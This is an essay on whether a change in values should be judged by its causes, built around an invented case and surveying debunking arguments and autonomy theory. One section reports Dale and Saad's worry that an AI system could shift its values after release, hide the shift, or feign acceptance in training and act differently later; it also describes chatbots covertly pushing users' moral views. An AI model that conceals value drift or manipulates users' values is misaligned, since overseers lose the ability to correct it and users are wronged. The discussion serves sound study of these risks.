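# Judging value change by its causal history rather than its content

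## What does it mean to judge a change of values by how it came about?

People's values change over their lives, and societies' values change over generations. The causes include argument, grief, parenthood, a new job, advertising, drugs and the company a person keeps. Philosophers have long asked whether the cause of a value should affect how seriously we take it. Artificial intelligence researchers have recently taken up the question because chatbots and recommendation systems are now among the causes. Common sense suggests that the cause does matter. If one friend loses her religion after years of study and another loses his after a blow to the head, most people would want to hear her reasons and would want him to see a doctor, even though the two now hold the same opinion.

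An invented case makes the question easier to handle. Mara eats meat and sees nothing wrong with it. A year later she firmly believes that eating animals is wrong. The time in between could have gone in five ways:

- **Reading.** She spends the year on books and arguments from both sides and changes her mind by degrees.
- **The job.** She joins an organisation where her pay and her friendships depend on holding the view.
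- **The chatbot.** She talks most evenings with a chatbot that picks its messages by their tested effect on people like her, whether or not the messages are true.
- **The drug.** She takes a drug, and the conviction arrives with it.
- **The animals.** She works with animals for six months and comes out of it unable to eat them.

In all five versions, Mara ends up with the same new value and holds it equally firmly, so the versions can differ only in how she came to hold it.

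### What counts as a value change

A value change is a lasting change in what a person or society treats as worth wanting, doing or protecting. A change in factual belief alone does not count. If Mara gave up sausages because she had read that they cause cancer, her diet would change but her values would stay the same. In *1. Premise one* (2023), part of a series of essays on value change and AI, Nora Ammann distinguishes three forms of value change. A new value can replace an old one, a new value can be added to the old ones, or an existing value can be refined, as when someone who took honesty to mean not saying false things comes to think it also rules out misleading silence. Her example of replacement is a woman who stops eating meat after changing her mind about the moral standing of animals, which is almost exactly Mara's case.

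A sceptic could say that Mara's values never changed, and that perhaps she always cared about suffering and only learned that pigs suffer. Ammann considers this objection using the example of someone who likes chocolates and loses interest in a yellow box on learning that it is empty, which nobody would call a change in values. She replies that a theorist can always posit a deeper, fixed value behind any change, and that an explanation that fits every possible case explains none of them. This seems right as a defence of value change in general, but it doesn't settle individual cases. Mara's year of reading probably mixed new facts with new values in proportions she couldn't state herself. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reserves "genuine" value change for shifts that leave a person no better informed or more rational than before. That definition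 might exclude the reading version, whereas the wider one includes it and so allows a comparison with the drug.

The definition also excludes two similar kinds of change. One is what Ammann calls "pretend" change, where someone acts against their values under compulsion, for instance at gunpoint. In the job version, Mara may well start this way, ordering the lentils because her boss is at the table. She has changed her values only if she would still order them after resigning. The other is a change that fades. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people who had used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as a thinking partner came away with altered value priorities, but the effect had receded by the next task.

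Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report an experiment closer to the example of Mara's chatbot. Fifty-three people rated the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that had secret instructions to move their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided morality. The direction of the push depended only on the person's initial rating. The chatbot tried to lower ratings above five and raise ratings below five, and it picked a direction at random when the rating was exactly five. Where it pushed for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 immediately afterwards and was 6.8 two weeks later. Where it pushed for severity, which happened with only 26 of the participants, the average rose from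 3.2 to 4.4 immediately afterwards and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings in the control conversations did not shift significantly.

The results call for caution because the chatbot pushed everyone except those who had started at exactly five towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people are asked again. The finding therefore depends heavily on the additional analyses used to exclude that explanation. Views on punishment followed much less consistently, and two weeks is a short time over which to judge a change of values. But the design does isolate what is troubling about the chatbot version, which is that the chatbot argued for leniency or severity according to the person's existing view, without considering which was right.

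### Three ways to judge Mara

A *content test* judges a value change by the content of the new values. Anyone applying it to Mara must first decide whether eating animals is wrong. She has improved if it is and gone astray if it isn't, and that verdict is the same in all five versions, whether the cause was the drug or good books.

A *process test* judges a value change by the causes that produced it, and the versions of Mara's change fare differently under it. Reading passes on almost any account, because the arguments changed her values through her ability to weigh them, and weak arguments would presumably have moved her less than strong ones. The drug fails on most accounts, because it would have worked just as well if there had been no reasons for the change. The chatbot looks bad too, because it would have kept any message that moved people and dropped any that didn't, whether or not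 the message was true. The job does badly for a more ordinary reason. If Mara had worked at a meat-packing firm with the same pay and equally warm colleagues, she might have ended the year keener on meat than she began it.

Mara's change is harder to judge if the animals caused it. She may have learned something from them that no book could have taught her, or she may have grown fond of a few goats and generalised. Six months in a slaughterhouse would also have been spent working with animals, but might have left her more at ease with killing. People who agree to judge by causes can still disagree about this case, because they disagree about which causes are good.

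An *endorsement test* asks whether the person approves of the change, either before or after it happens. The timing matters a great deal. A year ago, Mara would have said no in every version if asked whether she would like to end up thinking meat-eating wrong. If asked instead about how she would come to think so, she might have given five different answers. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call preferences about how one's preferences get formed "preference-change preferences". Many people would agree in advance to accept the conclusion of a good argument, whatever it turned out to be, but few would agree to let a chatbot optimise them.

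Ask Mara afterwards and she will probably approve in all five versions, since she now thinks that the change saved her from doing wrong. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give a version of the later test in symbols. An AI system's conduct is admissible only if

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}},$$

where τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end of it, D measures how dissatisfied the person is with those events when looking back from those preferences, and ε is the amount of dissatisfaction that the designers will tolerate. The trouble is that θ_T is itself a product of τ. A drug that installs a value and contentment with having it will score perfectly. Kanwal and Tran do not rely on this rule alone: they add, among other constraints, a separate cap on how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences.

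The same weakness turns up in practice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots in real life, includes written instructions for telling "value distortion" from legitimate development in a conversation. The instructions resemble a process test in requiring evidence that the AI caused the shift, but the signs of distortion they list are the person's later reactions, such as feeling "talked into" a position, resenting having deferred to the AI, or disowning the new view. A contented Mara would show none of these signs, so her evenings with the chatbot would count as harmless. The chatbot's influence has shaped the judgement that was supposed to check it. Process tests can have the same problem when the people assessing the causes have themselves been influenced by them.

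### Why look at causes at all

A process test is attractive because it can be applied now, whereas a content test for Mara would have to wait for moral philosophers to agree. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers a hundred questions, including one close to Mara's. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 48% accepted or leaned towards the view that eating both animals and animal products is ordinarily permissible, 26% would allow the products but not the meat, and 18% would allow neither. They also had no agreed theory from which to work out the answer. Virtue ethics, which starts from good character, drew 37%; deontology, which starts from duties, 32%; and consequentialism, which starts from outcomes, 31%, with some respondents backing more than one.

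People who disagree about the values themselves can also share this test. Suppose Mara has a brother who is a butcher and a neighbour who is a vegan. They will disagree about her new view of meat, but they could well agree that a drug is a bad way to acquire it and a year of reading is a good one. The neighbour would then have to reject the change if a drug caused it, despite sharing the new view, and the brother would have to accept the change if reading caused it, despite disliking the view. If their judgments about the causes always matched their judgments about meat, one would suspect that they were really judging the content of her view.

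A content test needs a standard, and the most readily available one is whatever the judges believe today. By that standard, every departure from present values looks like a loss, even those that later generations will be glad of. A process test allows for a value that looks wrong now but turns out to deserve acceptance, provided that people reach it in a respectable way.

A process test is still not neutral, because deciding which causes are respectable is itself a value judgement. Kanwal and Tran concede that once a model treats preferences as changeable, as theirs does, it cannot determine which changes are improvements without further normative commitments. The butcher and the vegan can do without a shared moral theory, but they need roughly the same idea of what good thinking looks like, and in the animals version they may not have even that.

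### The genetic fallacy

Logic teachers object that evaluating a belief by its origin commits the *genetic fallacy*. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that she would lose the election otherwise. Her motive is poor, but it would be a mistake to infer that her position is wrong. Mara's case in the job version is similar. Whether eating animals is wrong depends on animals and morality, not on her pay.

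Whether a belief is true is a different question from whether it is well supported, and the belief's history can help answer the second. *The Genetic Fallacy*, an essay on reasoning, asks what could determine a belief's reliability if its causes do not. People who trusted the chess computer Deep Blue could not check the millions of positions behind a move. They trusted the move because they knew what kind of process had produced it. Klement gives the example of someone with good vision who saw the cat on the mat from a few feet away in daylight. That history is an excellent reason to think that the cat is there.

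He also notices that a reliable origin supports a belief, but an unreliable origin does not count against it in the same way, because unreliable methods are mostly haphazard. A magic eight-ball, the toy that answers yes or no at random, is right half the time. To show from its origin that a belief is probably *false*, one would need a source that is wrong more often than right, and such sources are rare. So if Mara owes her conviction to the drug, it doesn't follow that eating animals is fine, only that her conviction adds nothing to the case against it. Philosophers call an argument of this kind a *debunking argument*.

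Even that applies only while she has no basis for the view besides the drug. *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, grants that a belief's origin is logically irrelevant to its truth when the person has independent justification for it. If Mara takes the drug in January and spends the rest of the year reading the books from the reading version, she may end up with good grounds for a view she first acquired for no reason. We would still want to know whether the drug had also affected how she read them.

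### Ammann's account of legitimate change

Another complaint about the drug and the chatbot, unrelated to evidence, is that somebody may have *wronged* Mara, even if her new view is correct. Ammann's distinction between legitimate and illegitimate value change applies to this complaint. She borrows "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes how an institution gained its power or exercises it, not whether its decisions are good. A voter can think an election result is terrible and still accept it as legitimate. Ammann holds that one can similarly object to how a person came by a value without first deciding whether the value is good.

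Ammann's criterion is self-determination. In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change*, she calls a change illegitimate when the person cannot determine and correct the course of the process, or when something significantly impedes their ability to do so. She illustrates this with people who come to love jazz. The first suspects he is missing something, listens attentively for weeks, and could stop whenever he liked. The second joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and psychoactive substances to instil the taste. The third drifts into it because a recommendation algorithm keeps showing him videos. Ammann considers the first change legitimate and the second illegitimate. She places the third in between, because nobody coerced him but he never set out to change, and the platform may have weakened his ability to stop and reconsider.

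By this criterion, Mara's change is legitimate in the reading version, and probably in the version with the animals if she could have quit. The chatbot is worse than the video-watcher's algorithm, because it selects for whatever works on her. The job version depends on how hard it would be for her to leave. The drug version is less simple than it looked. One reader of Ammann's essays brought up antidepressants, which can change what a person cares about but which few people would call illegitimate. If Mara knowingly took her drug to stop wanting meat, she determined the process at the start, even though she could not steer it afterwards. Ammann says that self-determination is only part of what makes a value change legitimate, and that her account is provisional.

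She is just as concerned about preventing good changes. In the abstract of her workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she asks that AI systems neither cause value change illegitimately nor prevent legitimate value change. Part of her argument, which comes from John Stuart Mill, is that people have so often been wrong about what matters that they should protect their ability to change their minds. Someone can take that ability away without manipulating anybody. An assistant that had learned Mara's tastes while she still ate meat could keep recommending steakhouses and never mention the book that would have started her reading. It would be serving her preferences faithfully, and her values would stay the same. A process test that only looks for bad changes will miss this, because no change has occurred.

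Another reader objected that legitimacy may not be what people should ultimately care about. An illegitimate change could still be acceptable if the person would approve of it both now and later, after learning more and thinking longer, and if its only defect was that the person couldn't turn back midway. The reader compared such a change to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. Mara's drug could be an example, if she took it knowingly. Under this proposal, a demanding endorsement test would in effect override the process test.

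Ammann found this appealing but was not persuaded. She doubted that there is a single better-informed self to consult, and pointed out that nobody knows what such a self would say. She also accepted that her criterion would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the button somehow secured legitimacy for each person. She thought that giving up on legitimacy risked something much worse.

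## When does the origin of a value give a reason to doubt it?

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives debunking arguments like the one about Mara's drug a general form:

- **Causal premise:** X explains why S believes that p.
- **Epistemic premise:** X is an off-track process.
- **Conclusion:** S's belief that p is unjustified.

An off-track process is a way of forming beliefs or values that would yield the same result whether or not the result were right. Kahane's simplest example is someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. The coin would have landed the same way whatever the truth was, so once she remembers how she formed the belief, she has no justification for keeping it. A process can also be off-track without being random. A doting mother who admires whatever her son does is predictable, but we learn just as little about him from her admiration, because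 she would have admired the opposite too.

The causal premise is more demanding than it looks, because it requires that the off-track cause leave no room for anything that does track the truth. Every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. Kahane suggests that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, which is no reason to doubt relativity. Similarly, showing that Mara opened her first book about animals to impress someone would not be enough if the arguments in the book then persuaded her.

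Debunking a belief by its origin matters most when no further reasons can be given for it. When someone gives reasons for a view, other people can check those reasons without considering how she came to hold it. But in ethics, the reasons tend to end in intuitions, such as the intuition that pain is bad in itself. If an intuition turns out to have a cause unrelated to whether it is true, often nothing else supports the belief.

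### The same argument with numbers

"Off-track" sounds all-or-nothing, but some processes are only slightly better than a coin. A *likelihood ratio* allows for degrees. It measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Let H be the claim that eating animals is wrong, and E the fact that Mara has come to believe it. Then

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}, \qquad \text{new odds on } H = \text{LR} \times \text{old odds on } H.$$

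Suppose an undecided friend of Mara's thinks, on other grounds, that there is a 40% chance that eating animals is wrong, which is odds of 2 to 3. The friend respects Mara's judgement, and estimates that a year of reading would bring her to this conclusion 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, a ratio of 3. On hearing that Mara has changed her mind, the friend multiplies the odds by 3, gets 2 to 1, and is now about 67% confident.

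Then the friend learns that there were no books, only the drug. The drug produces the conviction in 95% of the people who take it, whether or not the conviction is right. The likelihood ratio is 95 to 95, or 1, so the odds return to 2 to 3 and the friend's confidence returns to 40%.

The percentages are invented, but any others would show the same thing. A ratio of 1 removes only the confidence that Mara's conviction had added. The friend's confidence would fall below 40% only if the ratio were less than 1, meaning that the process produced the belief more often when it was false than when it was true. The coin also has a ratio of 1, as does persuasion that works equally well for true and false claims. When the ratio is above 1, the history supports the value, as in the histories that the philosopher Bernard Williams called vindicatory.

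Most real cases are mixed. If the friend thought the drug and the books were equally likely to have changed Mara's mind, the ratio would be about 1.35 and the friend would end up at 47%. Kahane reaches a similar view without the arithmetic, arguing that a belief should lose only part of its justification when an off-track influence explains only part of it.

### Joyce's pill and Street's dilemma

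The philosopher Richard Joyce has an example very like Mara's drug, which Sinclair, in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, quotes and examines. You have always believed that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. You then discover that somebody once slipped you a pill that makes people believe exactly that, and that another pill makes people believe he won. Joyce says that you should now put your belief on the "dubious list", though you have learned nothing to show that it is false. (Napoleon did lose.)

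Joyce thinks that natural selection did something similar to everyone. On his account, humans evolved a moral sense because cooperation benefited them in the long run, and people who felt that they *had* to cooperate were better at resisting short-term temptation. This could have happened even if no moral belief were true. Joyce thinks the problem remains even if evolution supplied only the capacity for moral thought and upbringing supplied the particular beliefs. He compares this to a different pill, one that makes you form beliefs about Napoleon, while irrelevant triggers in your surroundings determine which ones. Those beliefs would be no better justified. He concludes that no moral belief is justified, although he would keep morality as a useful fiction.

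Sharon Street draws a different conclusion from the same history. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) argues against *realism* about value, the view that some truths about what is good or worth doing hold independently of anyone's attitudes. Creatures that took danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants. This helps explain why people nearly everywhere value survival, look after their children and return favours. Street asks realists how this selection pressure relates to the independent truths they believe in.

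If realists say that evolution's influence on our values has no relation to the truth about what is valuable, then trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. Realists will want to reply that people can steer by thinking, and have done so for thousands of years. Street answers that reflection about values always tests some value judgements against others. If all our value judgements are contaminated, so are the ones we use to test the rest.

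Realists could instead say there is a relation, because ancestors who grasped the truths about value did better. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. Feeling that they ought to return favours made our ancestors return them, which benefited them whether or not the feeling was true to any fact about value. She compares the feeling to the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface. She thinks both answers fail, so she gives up realism and keeps the values.

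### How good is the evidence for the causal premise?

Street admits that her evolutionary story is speculative. Levy and Levy (2020), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, think that both her version and Joyce's face serious problems. Joyce relied partly on the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who found that American children distinguish moral rules from conventions by about the age of three. Some later studies found that the distinction emerges only in the late teens, and others found that its boundary varies between cultures. In one of these studies, Brazilians judged that having sex with a shop-bought chicken before cooking it was immoral, while Americans found it repellent but only unconventional. Such a private act also has little to do with cooperation, which the moral sense is supposed to protect on Joyce's account.

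Dale (2022), in *The evolution of moral belief*, defends a weaker claim, that evolution gave people biases that make some norms more likely to catch on than others. His main example is incest. In Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated people who grew up together hardly ever married or had sex with one another, although nobody had told them not to. Almost every recorded society has a norm against incest, but some encourage marriage between first cousins while others forbid marriage to anyone in the tribe. An inherited aversion, with local culture determining the details, would produce that pattern. Dale therefore changes the premise to the claim that natural selection explains most moral beliefs "to a significant extent".

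By the arithmetic above, if selection only partly explains a value, it justifies only a partial reduction in confidence in that value. Incest is about the most favourable case a debunker could choose. Selection's contribution to people's views about property or meat is much less clear.

Kahane thinks the biological details hardly matter, because random genetic drift would be even more like a coin toss than selection is. Levy and Levy reply that debunkers rely on claims from biology, and those claims must be true to give us reason to worry. Recent changes are easier to judge in this respect because we can test their causes with controlled experiments, which we can't do for our evolutionary past. Teng and colleagues, for example, could compare their persuasive chatbot with control conversations.

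Street's argument may also not depend on evolution. Klenk (2017), in *Old Wine in New Bottles*, points out that her reasoning would work with any causes, so long as moral facts were not among them. He argues that the real problem for realists is an older puzzle from the philosophy of mathematics about how anyone could have reliable beliefs about things that cause nothing. If Klenk is right, the puzzle doesn't help with Mara's case, because it applies to the books as much as to the drug.

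A causal explanation that never refers to a moral truth is also not enough to cast doubt on a value. Sinclair imagines judging that Jones's act of torture is wrong because it causes unwanted agony. An explanation of that judgement could include the agony and an evolved capacity for moral thought without referring to wrongness. But if the agony is what *makes* the act wrong, the judgement is a response to the right thing. Similarly, a full account of how Mara changed during her six months with the animals would include frightened goats and sleepless nights, but whether those experiences led her toward a correct view depends on whether animal suffering matters morally. Judging the cause therefore depends partly on a moral assumption.

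### Can debunking stop once it has started?

Peter Singer and Joshua Greene use debunking selectively. Both favour utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but would not push a man into its path to save the same five. Greene suggests that this is because our ancestors evolved a strong aversion to hand-to-hand violence, which is ancient, whereas killing by pulling a switch is too recent to trigger that aversion. Singer argues that it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing has been possible for a million years or only two hundred. Both think this counts against the intuitions behind deontology and in favour of utilitarianism.

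Kahane objects that the argument undermines more than its proponents intend. Greene asks whether we can in good conscience neglect distant children just because evolution left us unmoved by people far away. But evolution also explains why we care about nearby children, so one might as easily conclude that we needn't help anybody. Saying that reason extended our concern from neighbours to strangers doesn't help, because extending a concern doesn't justify it. Kahane imagines a man who counts the blades of grass in his back garden and is told that, since his garden is nothing special, he should count all the grass in the world. If counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is no improvement. Utilitarians also need to believe that pleasure is good and pain is bad, and few beliefs are easier to explain by natural selection.

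This would be a problem for a process test, because the test could not separate good changes from bad. If evolution lies behind every value and is off-track, all five versions of Mara's change fail, including the year of reading, because the books built on a concern for suffering that she had inherited.

I think the best solution is to apply the test to the change in a value rather than to the value's whole history. Mara had the same evolutionary past before and after she came to object to eating meat, so that past cannot explain why her view changed. The books or the drug can, and we can compare those. But this comparison takes Mara's starting point for granted, so we can use it to judge whether the year improved her view by standards she already had, not whether those standards were any good.

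In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova argues that nobody could do without a starting point. She presents debunkers with a dilemma about whether we may rely on any moral beliefs when answering them. If we may, we can start from modest beliefs, such as that pain is bad and survival is generally good. Evolution pushed us towards these beliefs, so it led us to at least some moral truths, and we can use them to correct our other moral beliefs.

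Debunkers will say that relying on our moral beliefs here begs the question, like telling an optometrist that you can't be colour-blind because the chair looks blue and *is* blue. But if we set every moral belief aside, then for all we know morality could be about anything, including throwing ourselves off cliffs. Vavova says that we would then have no way of telling that evolution led us away from morality. She compares this to judging how likely it is that two sealed boxes hold the same sort of thing. If we have no idea what is in either, we can't say that they probably differ.

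One might object that someone who knows nothing about a subject can still recognize a hopeless method. If I pick the nineteenth American president by drawing one of 45 names from a hat, I know that I am probably wrong. Vavova replies that I do know something about the subject. I know that exactly one of those people was the nineteenth president, and that the draw doesn't favor the right name. Evidence of error always needs some background knowledge of this kind.

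Her point is easier to see in the case of Mara's friend, who went back to 40% after learning about the drug. That figure was based on other beliefs about animals and suffering. If debunking removes all of those beliefs too, there is no figure to go back to. We would have lost our grounds for thinking that our values were right without gaining any for thinking them wrong. That might still be a serious problem, but it is the ordinary sceptical problem of having to prove that we aren't dreaming, and it isn't specific to how we evolved.

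Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, tries to revive the global argument with a story about aliens. They resemble us in almost every way, including their ethics, but they think it wrong to enter certain forests. When human explorers ask why, the aliens say that the forests are forbidden. The explorers work out that the ground there once contained radioactive thorium, and that selection probably favoured aliens whose genes kept them away. The thorium decayed into lead long ago. Surely the aliens should now stop trusting their sense of the forbidden, at least until they find some independent check on it. Koon argues that if realism is true, we are in the same position with all of morality.

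The verdict about the forests is hard to dispute, but these aliens can use the rest of their ethics to ask whether walking into a wood hurts anyone. That makes the case a good example of selective debunking. Without their other values, the verdict would be much less obvious.

### If there are no moral truths to track

Asking whether our values track the truth assumes that there is a truth about value to track. Kahane thinks debunkers in ethics have overlooked how much they assume here. He says their argument needs *objectivism*, because if our deepest concerns are what make things valuable, there is no further truth about value for those concerns to miss. He notes the odd result that someone who felt threatened by Singer and Greene's arguments could save her intuitions just by changing her mind about what kind of thing a moral truth is.

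Street rejects independent truths about value but still allows for mistakes. On one view she describes, a judgement is true for a person if it would survive *reflective equilibrium*, meaning that the person would still hold it after testing all their value judgements against one another and against the facts. A man who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment is mistaken if that opinion would not survive. On this view, a process is off-track if it would produce a judgement whether or not that judgement would survive. The ratio works as before, with "Mara would still think so after full reflection" in place of "eating animals is wrong". The drug still scores 1. The books presumably score higher, since a year of reading involves a fair amount of reflection.

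Street grounds evaluative truth in the attitudes people have, "however we originally came to have them", so origins matter less on this view than they seem to. A value that came from a drug would become one of the values a person uses to judge the others. If it conflicted with the rest, she might reject it on reflection. But a stronger drug could change so many of Mara's values at once that none would conflict with the new one.

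Vavova and Sinclair doubt that debunking arguments need to assume objectivism. Vavova's argument assumes only that morality is about more than having descendants, which people who reject realism usually accept too. Sinclair requires only that moral judgements be the kind of thing that can be justified. On either view, rejecting moral realism would not by itself remove the doubt about Mara's drug-induced conviction.

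### What if an AI system accepted these arguments?

An AI system could encounter the same arguments and apply them to the values that people had tried to give it. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines what might follow, but reports no experiments. The worry doesn't depend on the arguments being sound, because a bad argument would still change the system's values if it convinced the system.

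Suppose developers train a system without exposing it to debunking arguments, and it first encounters them after release. Its values could then shift when the developers think their work is finished, and it might have reason to hide the shift. Keeping it ignorant of these arguments would be difficult because their premises appear throughout writing about biology and knowledge. A capable system might notice that the arguments were missing and infer that someone had removed them because they would justify changing its values.

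Teaching an AI system to accept only the good arguments also has risks. The system might ignore an argument during training so that it could respond in its own way after release. Dale and Saad compare this to a child with a strict religious upbringing who leaves her doubts alone until she reaches freer surroundings. Another system might rightly learn to distrust favouritism towards humans because this bias grew out of tribal instincts, and then reject the importance of friends and family on the same grounds. It might also question the origin of its own values, since it would know that people chose them and that people often instil values for reasons that have little to do with truth. Dale and Saad point out that training people to pursue a goal sometimes backfires for similar reasons, when the learners come to think that they know better than their teachers or that their teachers influenced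 them unduly.

Dale and Saad recommend erring on the side of changing too little, because a bad response to debunking could make a safe system dangerous, while a good one would not make a dangerous system safe. The likelihood ratio gives another reason for caution. If a system learned that natural selection explains why people think early death is bad, it would have learned nothing in favour of killing anyone. Too much caution would preserve bad values along with good ones, so they also want human overseers to be able to correct the system later.

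Dale and Saad tentatively propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. They suggest testing this by giving three copies of GPT-4 different moral theories and showing them made-up evidence that debunks the belief that premature death is bad. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person does not exist. If the rule is unanimity, one vote against the killing is enough for the parliament to pass the test. Dale and Saad concede that the parliament suits only situations where doing nothing is safe, which rules out driving on a motorway. Three copies of one model would also share most of their training, so an argument that fooled one of them might well fool the others.

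## What history must a value have to be a person's own?

A debunking argument is about whether a value is likely to be right. Someone who found out about Mara's drug might instead worry that her new view of meat isn't really *hers*. Philosophers discuss this as a question of *autonomy*, or self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that most theories of autonomy require a person to be competent, which covers abilities such as reasoning and self-control, and to act on values that are authentically her own. The drug may leave Mara as competent as ever. Philosophers disagree about whether a value's history helps to make it authentically hers.

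### The view that history is irrelevant

Harry Frankfurt thought that a value needs no particular history to be a person's own. He started from the fact that people have desires about their desires. One addict hates his craving for a drug and fights it, but always loses. Another has the same irresistible craving but is delighted with it, and would try to revive it if it faded. Frankfurt held that the contented addict makes the craving his own by siding with it, while the miserable one can fairly describe his as an alien force. On this view, a desire is a person's own if he identifies with it now. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes a later statement of the view. If someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it fits well enough with the rest of his psychology, then for the purposes of his responsibility "it really does not matter how he got that way".

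Mara passes this test in all five versions of her story, provided that she has no reservations. A machine would also pass, from the moment it was switched on, if engineers gave it a desire to look after people, a further desire to act on that desire, and a personality in which nothing conflicts with either. Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, accepts this result. Using the example of Andrew, the household robot in Isaac Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man", he argues that an intelligence built to be like us in the relevant ways would be no less free for having been programmed. Frankfurt likewise said that if a manipulator gave someone an entirely new character, that person would be responsible for what they did with it.

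Critics reply that whoever installs a desire can also install the person's approval of it. If we then ask whether that approval is the person's own, we seem to need a third-level desire that approves of the approval, and so on.

### Christman's three conditions

John Christman proposed looking at how the desire formed. According to Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

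1. she did not resist its development when she attended to that process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
2. her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection;
3. her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

He uses "desire" broadly enough to include values, though Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, conceded that the focus on desires had been narrow.

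The first test is whether Mara resisted the process that changed her values, or would have resisted if she had known how it worked. The books pass, because she knew she was reading them and had no objection to their changing her mind. The chatbot probably fails, because she followed the conversations but didn't know how it chose its messages, and would probably have resisted if she had. Aylsworth, in *Autonomy and Manipulation*, reaches the same verdict about Maya, whose social media sites play on her unconscious fears until she buys things she doesn't need. The drug fails if somebody slipped it into Mara's coffee, but may pass if she took it to stop wanting meat. Aylsworth gives the similar case of a smoker who has tried everything else and goes to a hypnotist, not caring how the hypnotist does it. The job could pass or fail, since some people are happy to pick up their colleagues' opinions.

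Suppose Mara spent those six months trying hard not to get attached to the goats. Because she resisted, she fails Christman's test on a literal reading, but people who change their minds after a long struggle often seem to own the result more than anybody. Christman could answer that a reluctant convert resists the conclusion and not the process. That answer works for someone arguing with a book, but less well for Mara, because growing attached to the goats was the process.

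The condition about inhibited reflection deals with causes that change a person's values and also hinder her from reflecting on the change. A drug that made Mara placid as well as opposed to meat would fail this condition even if she never minded it. In the job version, fear of losing her friends might keep her from thinking about why her opinion had changed.

Christman requires only minimal rationality. A person's beliefs must not plainly contradict one another, and her preferences must not run in a circle. Aylsworth thinks ordinary consumers can meet this standard, though young children and some brainwashed cult members can't. The ban on self-deception is stricter. If Mara tells herself that the arguments won her over when it was really the salary, the job version fails this condition.

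Several of these verdicts depend on what Mara would accept, as Christman intends. He replies to his critics that, for any process they say subverts autonomy, he can imagine someone who would autonomously want her choices formed that way. His theory is therefore partly an endorsement test, applied to the cause of the change instead of the result. It also shares that test's weakness, since the drug would influence Mara's answer if we asked her *today*. Weimer (2009) makes this complaint in *Beyond History* about Christman's later theory, which asks whether a person would feel alienated from a value after reflecting on its history.

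### Bypassing

Alfred Mele objected that Christman's conditions leave out the person's present state. Weimer retells Mele's example of Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict so that she can study addiction from the inside. She later concludes that the experiment is too dangerous, but finds that she can't stop. Alice meets Christman's conditions because she chose the process and understood it, yet the craving now controls her. Mele (1993) reports in *History and Personal Autonomy* that Christman was willing to require present rationality too. That wouldn't solve the problem, because Alice is rational when she judges that she should quit.

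A value can be a person's own even if they are unable to give it up. Martin Luther supposedly told his judges that he could do no other, and nobody concludes that his convictions belonged to someone else. Weimer suggests that a person instead needs to be able to notice when new evidence is a reason to reconsider, and then to act on it. Suppose that on the night before his hearing, Luther had seen reliable evidence that a translator had forged the passages Luther relied on. If he couldn't even take it in, we would start to wonder whether he still controlled his convictions.

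Mele's best-known case, from his book *Autonomous Agents* (1995), is about two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth is equally talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to work like Ann. When ordinary persuasion fails, he hires brainwashers to replace Beth's values with Ann's without her knowledge. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, when she reflects on her new life, approves of it just as warmly.

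If Ann's devotion to philosophy is her own and Beth's isn't, their present psychology can't explain the difference, because they are now alike in that respect. Weimer points out that the brainwashers needn't damage Beth's powers of reflection. They can make the new values so central to her outlook that she uses them to judge everything else and seldom thinks to judge the values themselves.

Mele calls it *bypassing* when someone's values are changed without engaging their capacity to assess reasons or related capacities, such as the ability to revise their principles or to identify with a value after informed reflection. In his theory, a value is compelled, and so not authentically a person's own, if it was produced by bypassing these capacities and she is now practically unable to shed it. Bypassing does not make a value compelled if she arranged it herself, or if she has, or used to have,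 other values that would support the new one (unless those were implanted too).

On this account, a drug that somebody slipped to Mara gives her a compelled value only if she cannot give that value up. If a month's thought could dislodge the conviction and she keeps it anyway, Mele's condition does not rule it out as her own. The condition also exempts the drug she took on purpose. Working with animals may leave her unable to eat them, much as Luther was unable to recant, but nothing obviously bypassed her judgement. The chatbot is harder to classify because it worked by talking to her.

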